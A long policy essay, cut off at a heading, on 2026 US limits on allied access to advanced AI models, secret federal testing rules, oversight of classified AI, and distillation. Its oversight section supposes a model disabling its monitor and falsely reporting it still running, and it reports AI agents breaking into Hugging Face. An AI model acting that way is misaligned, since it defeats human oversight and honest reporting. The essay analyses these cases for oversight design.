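When the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, it made no exception for allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), but the directive barred it too. The Economist's *Australia locked out of Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* reports that allied governments had spent months securing access to Mythos for departments, banks and companies. Those governments, including the United States' four partners in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand), lost it overnight.

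### Who got access back

Allies kept the earlier Mythos Preview, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that Britain asked for an exemption from the directive, but a source close to Trump said there was "zero chance" of one.

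The public in allied countries regained access to Fable 5 on July 1, after less than three weeks, but allied institutions waited much longer for Mythos 5. On June 26 the US government cleared more than 100 organisations, all American, to use it. The exemption covered their foreign employees, so a British analyst at an approved American bank could use the model while the British government could not. After the directive ended, Anthropic said it would coordinate with the US government on adding foreign partners. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the company had offered Mythos to the European Union in early June, days before the directive. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 only in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. By then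 Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which the agency did not get.

Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute as well, the first time a developer had launched a major model without letting the institute test it. Later that month Politico revealed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. The official reason was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all US classified systems within hours. If that is true, the reason is a serious one. But British networks probably share many of the same weaknesses, so delaying the institute's tests to protect American systems left British ones exposed for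 longer.

The White House dropped the request in October after British lobbying. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but would not promise that the arrangement would last. He said a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

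### Britain's nuclear exclusion, 1946 to 1958

The Economist compares the June directive with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which ended a much closer partnership. Britain had given the United States its early nuclear research, and British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the two governments promised not to use the bomb against others, or tell others about it, without each other's consent. A year later Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full cooperation after the war. Both agreements were secret, and most of the legislators who passed the Act did not know about them. The Act defined the secrets by subject and made no exception for Britain.

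The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. British scientists still had the knowledge they had gained before the Act, and William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design. In 1948 the United States offered information on a few topics. In return, Britain gave up its say over the use of American bombs and much of its claim to uranium from the Belgian Congo. Talks about wider sharing began in 1949 but collapsed after Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had gone to Los Alamos with the British team, confessed in January 1950 to spying for the Soviet Union.

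Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. That autumn the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, which made American leaders more eager to pool research with allies. In July 1958 Congress allowed officials to share weapon designs with an ally that had made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. Only Britain qualified, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the next day. Britain was soon building its own version of an American hydrogen warhead. In 2024 the two governments made the agreement permanent.

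The nuclear break lasted almost 12 years, while the June directive lasted 18 days. Much of the difference is legal. Lutnick could end his directive by sending another letter, but no president could restore full nuclear sharing until Congress changed the law. An AI secrecy law copied from the 1946 Act, with no section on allies, could easily cause another long break.

### The channels for sharing secrets

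The United States has general security agreements with dozens of countries. Each side promises to protect the other's classified information roughly as well as the owner does, use it only for the agreed purpose, and get the owner's consent before passing it to anyone else. These agreements do not oblige either side to share. A separate policy on disclosing classified military information requires American officials to check, among other things, that the United States will gain at least as much as it gives away.

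Officials record their decisions in release markings. NOFORN means no foreign national may see the information, while "REL TO USA, GBR" allows release to Britain. They could mark the hacking model's weights NOFORN and still give Britain a report on the flaws it had found in British banking software.

The Five Eyes alliance grew out of an agreement on intercepted communications that Britain and the United States signed in March 1946, five months before the Atomic Energy Act became law. The agencies exchange most of what they collect and many of their methods, though each can withhold some. This makes the alliance a natural channel for sharing a model that breaks into networks. *Europe 2031*, a scenario described by the New Statesman (2026), puts Britain in the top tier of access to American AI because it is a member, and most European countries in the second. The June cut-off showed that membership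 does not guarantee access when a different department makes the decision.

Sharing secret nuclear information requires a more formal agreement. Under Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, the president must find that the sharing will not be an unreasonable risk, and Congress has 60 days in session to block the agreement. The ally must promise not to pass the information on without American consent. Section 144 sets out what officials may share and why. Several allies can receive what they need for defence planning, but weapon designs are still subject to the "substantial progress" test. None of this covers the hacking model, so Congress would have to write an equivalent for AI.

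AUKUS, the partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in 2021, uses both kinds of channel. Its submarine programme needed a nuclear agreement under section 123, while a second programme covers other advanced technology, including AI. At a trial in England in April 2023, the three countries used AI on drones and ground vehicles to find military targets, retrained the models in flight and exchanged them. These specialised military models are much easier to share than a general-purpose model that a private company also sells.

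Since September 2024, approved organisations in the three countries have been able to exchange many defence items without an arms export licence. This exemption did not help in June, because the Commerce Department runs its own export rules. Classification could make the exemption more useful, since classified items generally fall under the arms rules. But the exemption removes only the need for a licence, and officials would still have to decide to release the model.

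### Weights, supervised access or test results

No channel determines how much of a classified model an ally would get. The table shows the most likely outcome if Britain asked for the hacking model.

| Channel | What Britain would probably receive | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| General security agreement | Test results, case by case | The agency that classified them |
| Five Eyes | Test results and supervised access for intelligence agencies | The NSA or another intelligence agency |
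| AUKUS | A specialised version for a joint military project | The Pentagon, under arms export rules |
| A nuclear-style agreement for AI | Possibly the weights and part of the training recipe | The president, unless Congress objected |

Test results are the easiest to release. A British bank could learn from a short report which software to repair, but it could not ask the model about a system that the Americans had not tested.

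Under supervised access, British staff would send questions to a copy of the model on a computer that Americans controlled. The Americans could record every question and end the access at any time. This is a disadvantage for Britain, because the questions would show which of its own networks it thought were weak and which foreign ones it wanted to enter.

If Britain had the weights, it could use the model unobserved, tune it or distil a smaller one from it, and the United States could not switch it off. The United States accepted this kind of copying with nuclear weapons in 1958, when Britain already had a hydrogen bomb. It seems unlikely to accept it for a country with no comparable AI model, so most allies could expect supervised access at best.

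Under all these arrangements, the United States could veto onward sharing. If British testers used the classified model to find a flaw in software that German hospitals also used, they might need American permission to warn Germany. An American agency that was exploiting the flaw could refuse it. If Britain had its own copy and tuned it on secret British reports, the copy would hold both countries' secrets, and either government could stop the other from passing it on.

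According to the Council on Foreign Relations, some people claim that Anthropic provoked the June directive by giving a South Korean telecommunications company a powerful version of the model without White House permission. Others dispute this.

### Allied nationals in American laboratories

An agreement with Britain would not by itself let a British engineer in San Francisco keep working on a classified model. Clearances normally require American citizenship. A foreigner with rare skills can get a limited access authorisation, but only up to the Secret level and only for information that the government could release to that person's country. If officials classified the model's weights as Top Secret, even an engineer from a Five Eyes country could not work with them.

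Helen Toner of Georgetown University told The Economist that shutting foreigners out of the models amounts to stopping a company's research, so she thought the June policy untenable. Some of the people who built the Mythos models are foreign nationals. Google would face the same problem on a larger scale, because its AI division, Google DeepMind, is headquartered in London.

During the Second World War, American officials admitted British scientists to Los Alamos on Britain's assurance that it had vetted them. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, was a Soviet spy. For AI, both governments could vet each researcher, which would be slower but would let labs keep more of their staff. Otherwise, foreign researchers might take home their knowledge of how to train the models, as William Penney did with his knowledge of the bomb.

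### Whether secrecy would push allies to build their own

Britain's bomb is the best evidence that cutting off an ally would push it to build its own technology, and there were similar reactions in 2026. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a group of companies, including the arms maker BAE Systems, that plans to design a "fully sovereign" British frontier model. The British government also has a £500 million fund for domestic AI developers, though it set this up before the directive, and private investors are putting another £1 billion into infrastructure.

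These sums are small for the purpose. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, and the sums together come to about 0.2% of that. Fortune (2026) reports that high energy costs, scarce capital and regulation have held back Europe's data centres. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, doubts that an administration that refused allies access to Fable would sell them enough chips to train an unrestricted copy.

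Leicht's point is strong, but allies have something to bargain with. In 1948 Britain had its claim to Congolese uranium. Today the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, which American AI depends on. In the week before the directive ended, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). They could make future cooperation depend on access to models.

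For most allies, though, using open-weight models would be much cheaper than building their own. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. An open-weight model may be several months behind, but nobody can withdraw it by letter. So secrecy would push allies away from American models, as claimed, but most would probably turn to open-weight models instead of building their own. The United States would lose customers and influence, partly to China, without gaining many new rivals at the frontier.

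### Whether sharing multiplies the points of theft

More copies of a model's weights mean more places to steal them from, but how much this matters depends on how well the American copy is protected. Suppose four allied governments each keep a copy, and each copy has an independent 2% chance of being stolen each year. If the American copy is equally safe, the allied copies raise the yearly chance that somebody steals the weights from 2% to nearly 10%. If the American developer is badly protected and has a 40% chance of losing the weights each year, the allied copies raise the total only to about 45%. Anyone who believes Harris and Harris's claim that Chinese spies are already inside every leading American developer should therefore worry more about the developers than about allies.

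Fuchs is the standard example of the danger. He gave Moscow details of the plutonium bomb, which he had access to because the United States shared the work with Britain. But Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at Los Alamos, independently passed on some of the same design, so excluding the British would not have kept it secret. Sharing can also expose the ally's secrets. The documents that the American contractor Edward Snowden took from the NSA in 2013 included many British ones.

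Supervised access avoids most of this risk, because the ally never holds the weights. Its staff could still leak results or try to distil the model, but the operator can limit and monitor their questions. The risk of theft is therefore a weak reason to exclude Britain's AI Security Institute, provided that it tests models on the developer's computers. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said the institute has more capacity overall than its American counterpart. Excluding it would also deprive the United States of some of the people best able to find out what the model can do.

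## The unpublished federal testing framework and oversight of secret AI work

The White House wanted American officials to test new models before the British institute did, but it has not published the rules for its own tests. Both the tests and the rules come from executive order 14409 of June 2, 2026.

### What the June order set up

The White House order required the Treasury Department, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian government networks, to produce a benchmark and a framework within 60 days.

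The NSA's director consults the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others before deciding that a model is a covered frontier model. The classified benchmark measures only hacking, so it would miss a model that was bad at it but could help design a pathogen.

Under the voluntary framework, a developer can give the government up to 30 days' access to a model, ask whether a model in training will be covered, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get early access. The government's 30 days come before the partners get the model. If the maker of the hacking model gave the government access on March 1 and allowed the full 30 days, its partners could start on March 31. The public would have to wait until the partners' exclusive access ended, and the order doesn't limit how long that access can last.

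Officials do not have to report to Congress or the public on any of this. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not use it to challenge the NSA director's decision. The order requires secrecy only for the benchmark, and many observers expected to be able to read the framework.

### What is known of the framework

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials met the August 1 deadline for the framework, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. A White House official said that the framework being unclassified did not mean the White House would "broadcast" it to everyone.

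On August 4 officials went through the text with a group of companies. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among them, and *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) adds Nvidia. Nobody could scan or photograph the document, so the companies have largely had to rely on memory. Officials also told them about plans for a public event to promote the framework, according to *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (Semafor, 2026).

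Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who spoke to Axios. They said it covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define either the abilities or the risk. Officials from several parts of the government would take part in the 30-day review. During that time, the company would keep the model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit its own employees' access.

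Limiting employees' access makes theft harder, but it could keep the company's safety researchers from working on the model for a month. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the planned release version. That makes sense for testing what customers will get, but a company's staff may use earlier versions for months, and those may have weaker safeguards.

In September, Axios reported that the framework had no process for companies to tell the public about harm a model caused before its release. The gap mattered because OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models.

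The government had also told its main civilian testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order, according to unnamed sources quoted in the Wall Street Journal and cited in Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*. In a letter published on June 30, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre resume publication (Senator Budd's office, 2026). The pause may have reduced public knowledge more than the classified benchmark did, because it interrupted reports that people had been reading, while the benchmark was new.

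### The records request and lawsuit

On August 7 Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of government power, asked four agencies for the framework, its legal authority and the names of the participating companies. It made the request under the Freedom of Information Act, which requires agencies to release records unless an exemption applies. It sued on September 1. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) asked for the records by September 30, arguing that legislators and investors were making decisions under rules they could not see.

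The White House science office soon released 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found little in them beyond the names of two officials who took part in the discussions.

In its main reply on October 30, the government listed 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld all of them. The table is based on Bot Mutiny's description of that list in *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

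| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, privileged government communications |
| Draft executive order on AI security, May 24 | 7 | Privileged government communications |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security, the same law, confidential business information |

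The national security claim looks weak for the framework itself. This exemption covers only properly classified records, and in August a White House official had described the framework as unclassified. Officials can classify a record after someone has requested it, but under the Obama administration's order a senior official must be personally involved and consider each document separately. In its letter, the government predicted "grave damage" from disclosure, wording that matches neither the "serious damage" required for Secret nor the "exceptionally grave damage" required for Top Secret.

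The other grounds also have problems. The cybersecurity law mainly protects technical information about threats and defences that companies share with the government, not rules written by officials. The privilege for internal deliberations usually covers drafts and advice, but this was a final text that officials had already shown to outsiders. Still, judges tend to defer to the government on national security, and one might well let it withhold the security requirements and release only the rest.

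The draft order is the only record the government cited as showing its legal authority. The 28 messages remain unseen, but the government describes them as identifying partners cleared for access before release, and says it drew the names from confidential customer lists. The earliest message dates from the day before OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. This fits Sam Altman's account of officials approving customers one by one, but it does not show that they rejected anyone.

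The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions by November 6, and no public text of the framework had appeared by early December.

### Whether the rules need to be secret

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. A test of whether a model can enter a hospital's network may contain a working route into it. Publishing the tests would also let developers train models to pass or fail them. There is also a case for keeping the partners secret, because a spy with a list of every organisation that has early access would know where to look for a way into the model.

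These reasons mostly do not apply to the framework. For example, a company cannot train a model to get around a rule on how long the government may keep the model. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 groups from left and right, including the Center for American Progress and Americans for Prosperity, accepted that officials might withhold some portions but asked for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The request seems about right, though some operational details, such as where the government stores the models, should probably stay secret.

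Without the framework's text, the public can't judge the quality or relevance of its benchmarks, as Aya Ibrahim, a senior fellow at the AI Now Institute, points out in the institute's *The new secret White House AI rulebook*. An easy test would produce reassuring results, and outsiders wouldn't know that the test was easy.

Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, objects that secrecy also helps the companies that have read the rules. A developer that knows how the government wants models stored can prepare during training, while a newcomer may find out only when it has a model to sell. Some companies may not volunteer for a process they know nothing about. Open-source developers have less to lose than the coalition suggests if the framework does exclude their models. A smaller company with a closed model near the threshold has more reason to complain. Gold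 (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, reports that two senators asked officials in October how much the industry had influenced the text.

The third objection is that officials are running a licensing system that Congress never authorised. The order requires no licence, but Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, and the June export directive showed companies what might happen if they did not cooperate. If the scheme is really voluntary, publishing it would do the government little harm and would help to show that companies are free to refuse. Representative Lori Trahan wants oversight to move to a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). She co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, which had not become law by early December.

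### Who oversees a programme that the public cannot see

The seven-page framework covers models that companies mostly intend to sell. If the government classified the hacking model and its successors, their training, tests and accidents would all be secret, and the public would depend on the few bodies allowed to inspect the work.

The law requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The armed services and appropriations committees receive reports on the Pentagon's special access programs. Members of Congress don't need security clearances, and they control funding, the strongest power any overseer has. But for the most sensitive programs, the Pentagon can limit briefings to the senior members of each committee.

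A briefing is of limited use to someone who cannot ask an expert about it. In 2003 officials briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller on a secret NSA surveillance programme but did not let him consult his staff. He wrote to the vice president that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not fully evaluate it. A senator who learned that the hacking model had passed 97% of its safety tests would be in the same position. Jurisdiction is also split among committees, so an NSA model would go to one set and a Los Alamos model to another, and neither would clearly be responsible for a model that the Commerce Department supervised.

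Inspectors general work inside agencies, can demand records, and report to both the agency's head and Congress. They can be effective even when their work is secret. In 2004 the CIA's inspector general found that interrogators had used methods the Justice Department had not approved, though the public could not read much of the report until 2009. However, a defence secretary can stop an investigation on national security grounds if he tells Congress, and presidents can dismiss inspectors general, as President Trump did with about 17 in January 2025. A judge later found those dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. Inspectors general also have little access to companies that have no contract with their agency.

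The director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) can order an agency to declassify improperly classified information, though the agency can appeal to the president. ISOO might object if officials classified a paper on cleaning French text. It would not examine whether the hacking model was safe, because a dangerous model can be properly classified. ISOO is also small and depends on cooperation. Vice President Dick Cheney's office stopped reporting its classification activity to ISOO in 2003 and refused an inspection the following year.

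Judges can read secret records in private, but somebody has to sue first, and the state secrets privilege can deprive that person of the evidence. The Supreme Court established the modern form of the privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). A military plane carrying secret equipment had crashed, and the widows of three civilians on board asked for the accident report. The Air Force said that releasing it would endanger national security, and the court accepted this without reading the report. The report, made public decades later, described maintenance failures and gave little detail about the equipment. In 2005 an appeals court declined to reopen the case, reasoning that even the details about the plane might have been sensitive at the time. Anyone harmed by a secret AI model could easily be in the widows' position, unable to obtain the log that showed what went wrong.

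Whistleblowers who work for intelligence agencies, as employees or contractors, can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency head then has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. The law forbids retaliation, including revoking a whistleblower's security clearance. But whistleblowers must use approved channels, which an agency head can obstruct. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld from Congress a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, although the inspector general had found it credible and urgent.

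These rules suit an engineer in an intelligence programme much better than an engineer at an AI company whose model has just been classified. A 2025 California law protects some AI company employees who report catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general. If the danger were classified, reporting it to a state lawyer without a security clearance might be a federal crime.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

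Congress once had a much stronger body for overseeing a secret technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives. No more than five members from each chamber could belong to the same party. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear programme, had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The later law on intelligence oversight uses the same phrase.

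Unlike other joint committees, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could send bills to both chambers, and nearly all nuclear legislation passed through it. It had its own cleared staff, later gained control over the Atomic Energy Commission's budget, and could study agreements with foreign countries before they took effect. Members often served for many years and learned the subject. The committee could also make secret work partly public. In 1957 it held long open hearings on radioactive fallout, where scientists argued about the health risks in front of reporters.

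The main fault of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was that it wanted the nuclear programme to grow. Its members pressed for the hydrogen bomb, nuclear submarines and nuclear power stations, sometimes harder than the Atomic Energy Commission did. Other committees had neither the information nor the authority to challenge it. In 1965, for instance, the commission told the committee's chairman that a serious reactor accident could do substantially more damage than it had estimated publicly in 1957. The commission did not publish the new study, and the public saw the working papers only in 1973. The committee had been warned, as the law intended, but this did little for people who lived near reactors.

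The committee also created a security problem. In January 1953 the physicist John Wheeler lost a document about the hydrogen bomb on an overnight train, and nobody ever found it. The document was an extract from a history written by the committee's staff.

Congress abolished the committee in 1977 and divided its work among several others. By then many in Congress thought it was too close to the industry. A joint committee on AI would end split jurisdiction and could hire people able to question a 97% pass rate. But it would probably attract members who wanted above all to stay ahead of China, and they might treat a safety problem as an awkward delay. Congress could reduce this risk by giving a second committee, with no role in promoting AI, access to the same safety reports.

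### If a secret model misbehaved

Suppose officials have classified the hacking model, and during a test it switches off the program that monitors it and falsely reports that the program is still running. The engineers conducting the test would know, as would their managers and probably the agency in charge. The law requires agencies to report significant intelligence failures to the intelligence committees, but the agency could reasonably decide that a fault caught in a test was not a failure. The inspector general would learn of it from a complaint or an audit that happened to cover the test.

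Engineers in another secret programme might never hear of the mistake, because they would have no official need to know. If they were training a model by the same method, they could repeat it. By contrast, an independent investigation of how the agents behaved in the Hugging Face break-in was available to any developer by late August.

Secrecy also reduces the number of people who might notice a rare fault. If a model switches off its monitor in one task out of 1,000, a cleared team that runs 1,000 tasks has a 37% chance of never seeing it. Customers who run a million tasks would trigger it about 1,000 times, though few of them would be watching for it. The cleared team can partly compensate by choosing tests likely to provoke the fault, but only for faults somebody has already thought of.

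Even the government may not notice a model that nobody plans to sell. The America First Policy Institute mentions reports that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June without facing export controls.

Outside researchers could not properly check an official account of the incident, because they would need the model to repeat the test and the logs to judge it. They could look for the same behaviour in weaker public models. Finding it would be useful, but failing to find it would not rule out a fault that appears only in stronger models.

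The obvious remedy is to use independent reviewers with security clearances. Arnold wanted independent computer scientists on the task force that would sort models into tiers. The June order already lets officials share the classified assessments with researchers, so an administration could start using such reviewers without a new law. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with clearances, has advised the government on secret defence projects since 1960.

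Reviewers of this kind know the science, but the agency usually chooses the questions and can keep the answers secret. To oversee the hacking model effectively, the reviewers would need to design their own tests, read all the logs and take their findings to Congress without the agency's permission. They would also need protection from dismissal. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency with access to secret surveillance programmes, published a critical report in 2014 on the NSA's collection of Americans' phone records. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum.

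Public summaries would cost less and could cover every model. De Mooy's proposal to publish the kinds of capability that matter and keep the detailed tests secret could extend to incidents. For the hacking model, a summary might state that it switched off its monitor in 8 of 400 test runs, that engineers then retrained it, and that it did so in none of the next 400. These figures would give an attacker almost no help, but a statistician could use them to work out that the true rate might still be as high as about 1 in 130, and could ask for more tests. A statistician could not do this if the summary said only that the agency had "resolved the issue".

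## What classification would prevent and what it would cost

Suppose Congress passed a secrecy law for private AI, and officials used it to classify the weights and training recipe of the hacking model. The model's abilities could still spread in at least seven ways, and classification would hinder some much more than others. The last column of the table shows whether ordinary security could give a company the same protection without a secrecy law.

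| How the ability spreads | Effect of classification | Could unclassified security do the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Publication by American researchers | Mostly stops it | Only if their employers want silence |
| Staff who change jobs | Slows it | Partly, through contracts and trade secret law |
| Insider theft | Slows it | Mostly |
| Network intrusion | Slows it | Mostly |
| Distillation from a public service | Stops it for the classified model | Only if the company stops open sales |
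| Independent discovery abroad | Hardly affects it | No |
| Open-weight release abroad | Does not touch it | No |

The table assumes that courts uphold the law, which is doubtful for a ban on publishing research.

### Publication, staff and theft

Leading American companies already publish little about their best methods, so a ban on publishing would mostly affect universities, smaller developers and people working alone. It would not bind anyone in China. It could still prevent some harm, because a paper can help people its author did not mean to help. In 1940 Rudolf Peierls, a physicist in England, wondered whether to publish a way to calculate how much material an explosive chain reaction needs, and then did so. Two Soviet physicists used his paper to estimate that a bomb would need only about 10 kilograms of material, according to the historian David Holloway in *David Holloway's Interview*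 (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018).

There are no good public figures on how much know-how researchers take with them when they change jobs. The threat of prosecution would probably slow its spread between American companies, though classification would be hard to enforce.

The public evidence on theft consists mostly of individual cases. Linwei Ding's first uploads from Google went unnoticed for 19 months. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and copied staff discussions of the company's technology, but had not reached the systems where it builds its models.

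Classification would bring isolated computers, vetting and monitoring. After Edward Snowden's leaks, for example, the NSA began requiring two authorised people to approve high-risk tasks, according to AI Frontiers. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of weight security, told the magazine that most work at AI companies needs no direct access to a frontier model's full weights, so the strictest rules would cover only small groups. Access to the training recipe would be much harder to restrict, since many of a company's researchers use parts of it every day.

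Even very strict secrecy sometimes fails. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak. FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) cites an official history that counted more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorised people, and about 100 cases of suspected espionage. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports the identification of a fourth Soviet spy. The four known spies were a tiny proportion of the staff but were enough to give Moscow the design of a bomb.

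### Distillation from a public service

More figures are available for distillation than for anything else classification might prevent, though most come from Anthropic, which wants it stopped. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access limits.

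By October the total had reached at least 44.8 million exchanges and roughly 49,000 accounts, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the think tank SCSP that uses Anthropic's figures. Anthropic linked 28.8 million of the exchanges to Alibaba. These took place over 45 days through almost 25,000 accounts, or 640,000 a day but only about 26 a day per account. A busy programmer might easily send that many, so such campaigns are hard to spot.

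These counts don't show how much the developers learned. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and assembled 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms and data.

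SCSP accepts that converging test scores do not prove distillation caused the convergence. Wildeford also calls the size of the transfer uncertain in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), China's commerce ministry says that distillation is normal practice and that some American companies have distilled Chinese models.

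The way models are trained gives good reason to think distillation helps. In one common kind of training, developers give a model hard problems and reward it for solutions that work, so it learns mainly from problems it can sometimes solve. CNAS (2026), another think tank, explains that a model already trained on good worked examples can solve more of these problems and therefore learns from harder ones. A follower can copy the examples from the leader's model instead of producing them.

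Taking the hacking model off the market would stop outsiders from distilling it. But developers routinely distil their own strong models to make cheaper ones for customers. If the hacking model's developer did this, the cheaper model would gain some of its hacking abilities, and a foreign developer could copy them from there. To prevent this, officials would have to control the cheaper models too.

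Anthropic's defences are milder. It looks for suspicious patterns across accounts, checks some customers' identities more strictly, shares warning signs with other companies, and is working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models. Toner (2026) told senators that companies have to balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to use. Nevo thinks nobody yet has a reliable way to stop outsiders from extracting sensitive information from an AI system connected to the internet.

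### What espionage gave the Soviet Union

The early history of nuclear weapons shows how well secrecy worked against spies and independent discovery. In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London passed on a secret British report that a uranium bomb was feasible. Moscow did nothing with it at first, partly because the German army was approaching and partly because Lavrenty Beria, the security chief, suspected a trap. Klaus Fuchs later supplied a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists used that design for their first bomb, which they tested in August 1949.

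Without espionage, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article on Holloway's history of the project. Spying therefore saved one and a half to three years. FAS cites estimates of about two years.

The spies could not supply uranium. Gordin argues in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that uranium shortages and damaged industry slowed the Soviet project most. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, had set up a trust that controlled 97% of the world's known uranium supply. After the war, a Soviet team found 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany. Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific leader, thought this had saved a year on the first experimental reactor.

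The hydrogen bomb is better evidence about independent discovery. In 1948 Fuchs gave Moscow an early American concept for one. One Soviet group received it, but the group that included the physicist Andrei Sakharov did not. The American concept turned out to be a dead end. Sakharov devised a different design, which the Soviet Union tested in 1953.

In November 1955 the Soviet Union tested a powerful two-stage bomb, three years after the Americans first tested one. Holloway thinks Soviet scientists worked out the design themselves, because the project's leaders wrote just before the test that they did not know whether the Americans had thought of it. The Soviet Union was thus three years behind with a bomb it designed alone, compared with four years for an earlier bomb it largely copied. By the 1950s it had factories and uranium that it had lacked in 1945, which probably explains much of the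 difference.

A public announcement can also prompt rivals to act, even when the technical details stay secret. Soviet physicists recommended work on a hydrogen bomb in the summer of 1949, but Beria did nothing. Then Truman announced in early 1950 that the United States would build one, and Stalin signed the orders for a Soviet hydrogen bomb within about four weeks. An AI company that announces a model with striking new abilities sends its rivals a similar signal, even if it does not explain how it built the model.

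Chips play roughly the role in AI that uranium plays in nuclear weapons. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that a developer with a tenth of a leader's computing power probably could not make up the difference by learning the leader's innovations. This argument applies to stolen methods but not to stolen weights, which are already trained.

Classification would not restrict foreign open-weight models, though it might slow their developers a little by preventing them from distilling American models. By most estimates, the best foreign open-weight models are less than a year behind the leading American ones. CAISI, the US government's civilian testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind.

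### Gross's study of wartime patents

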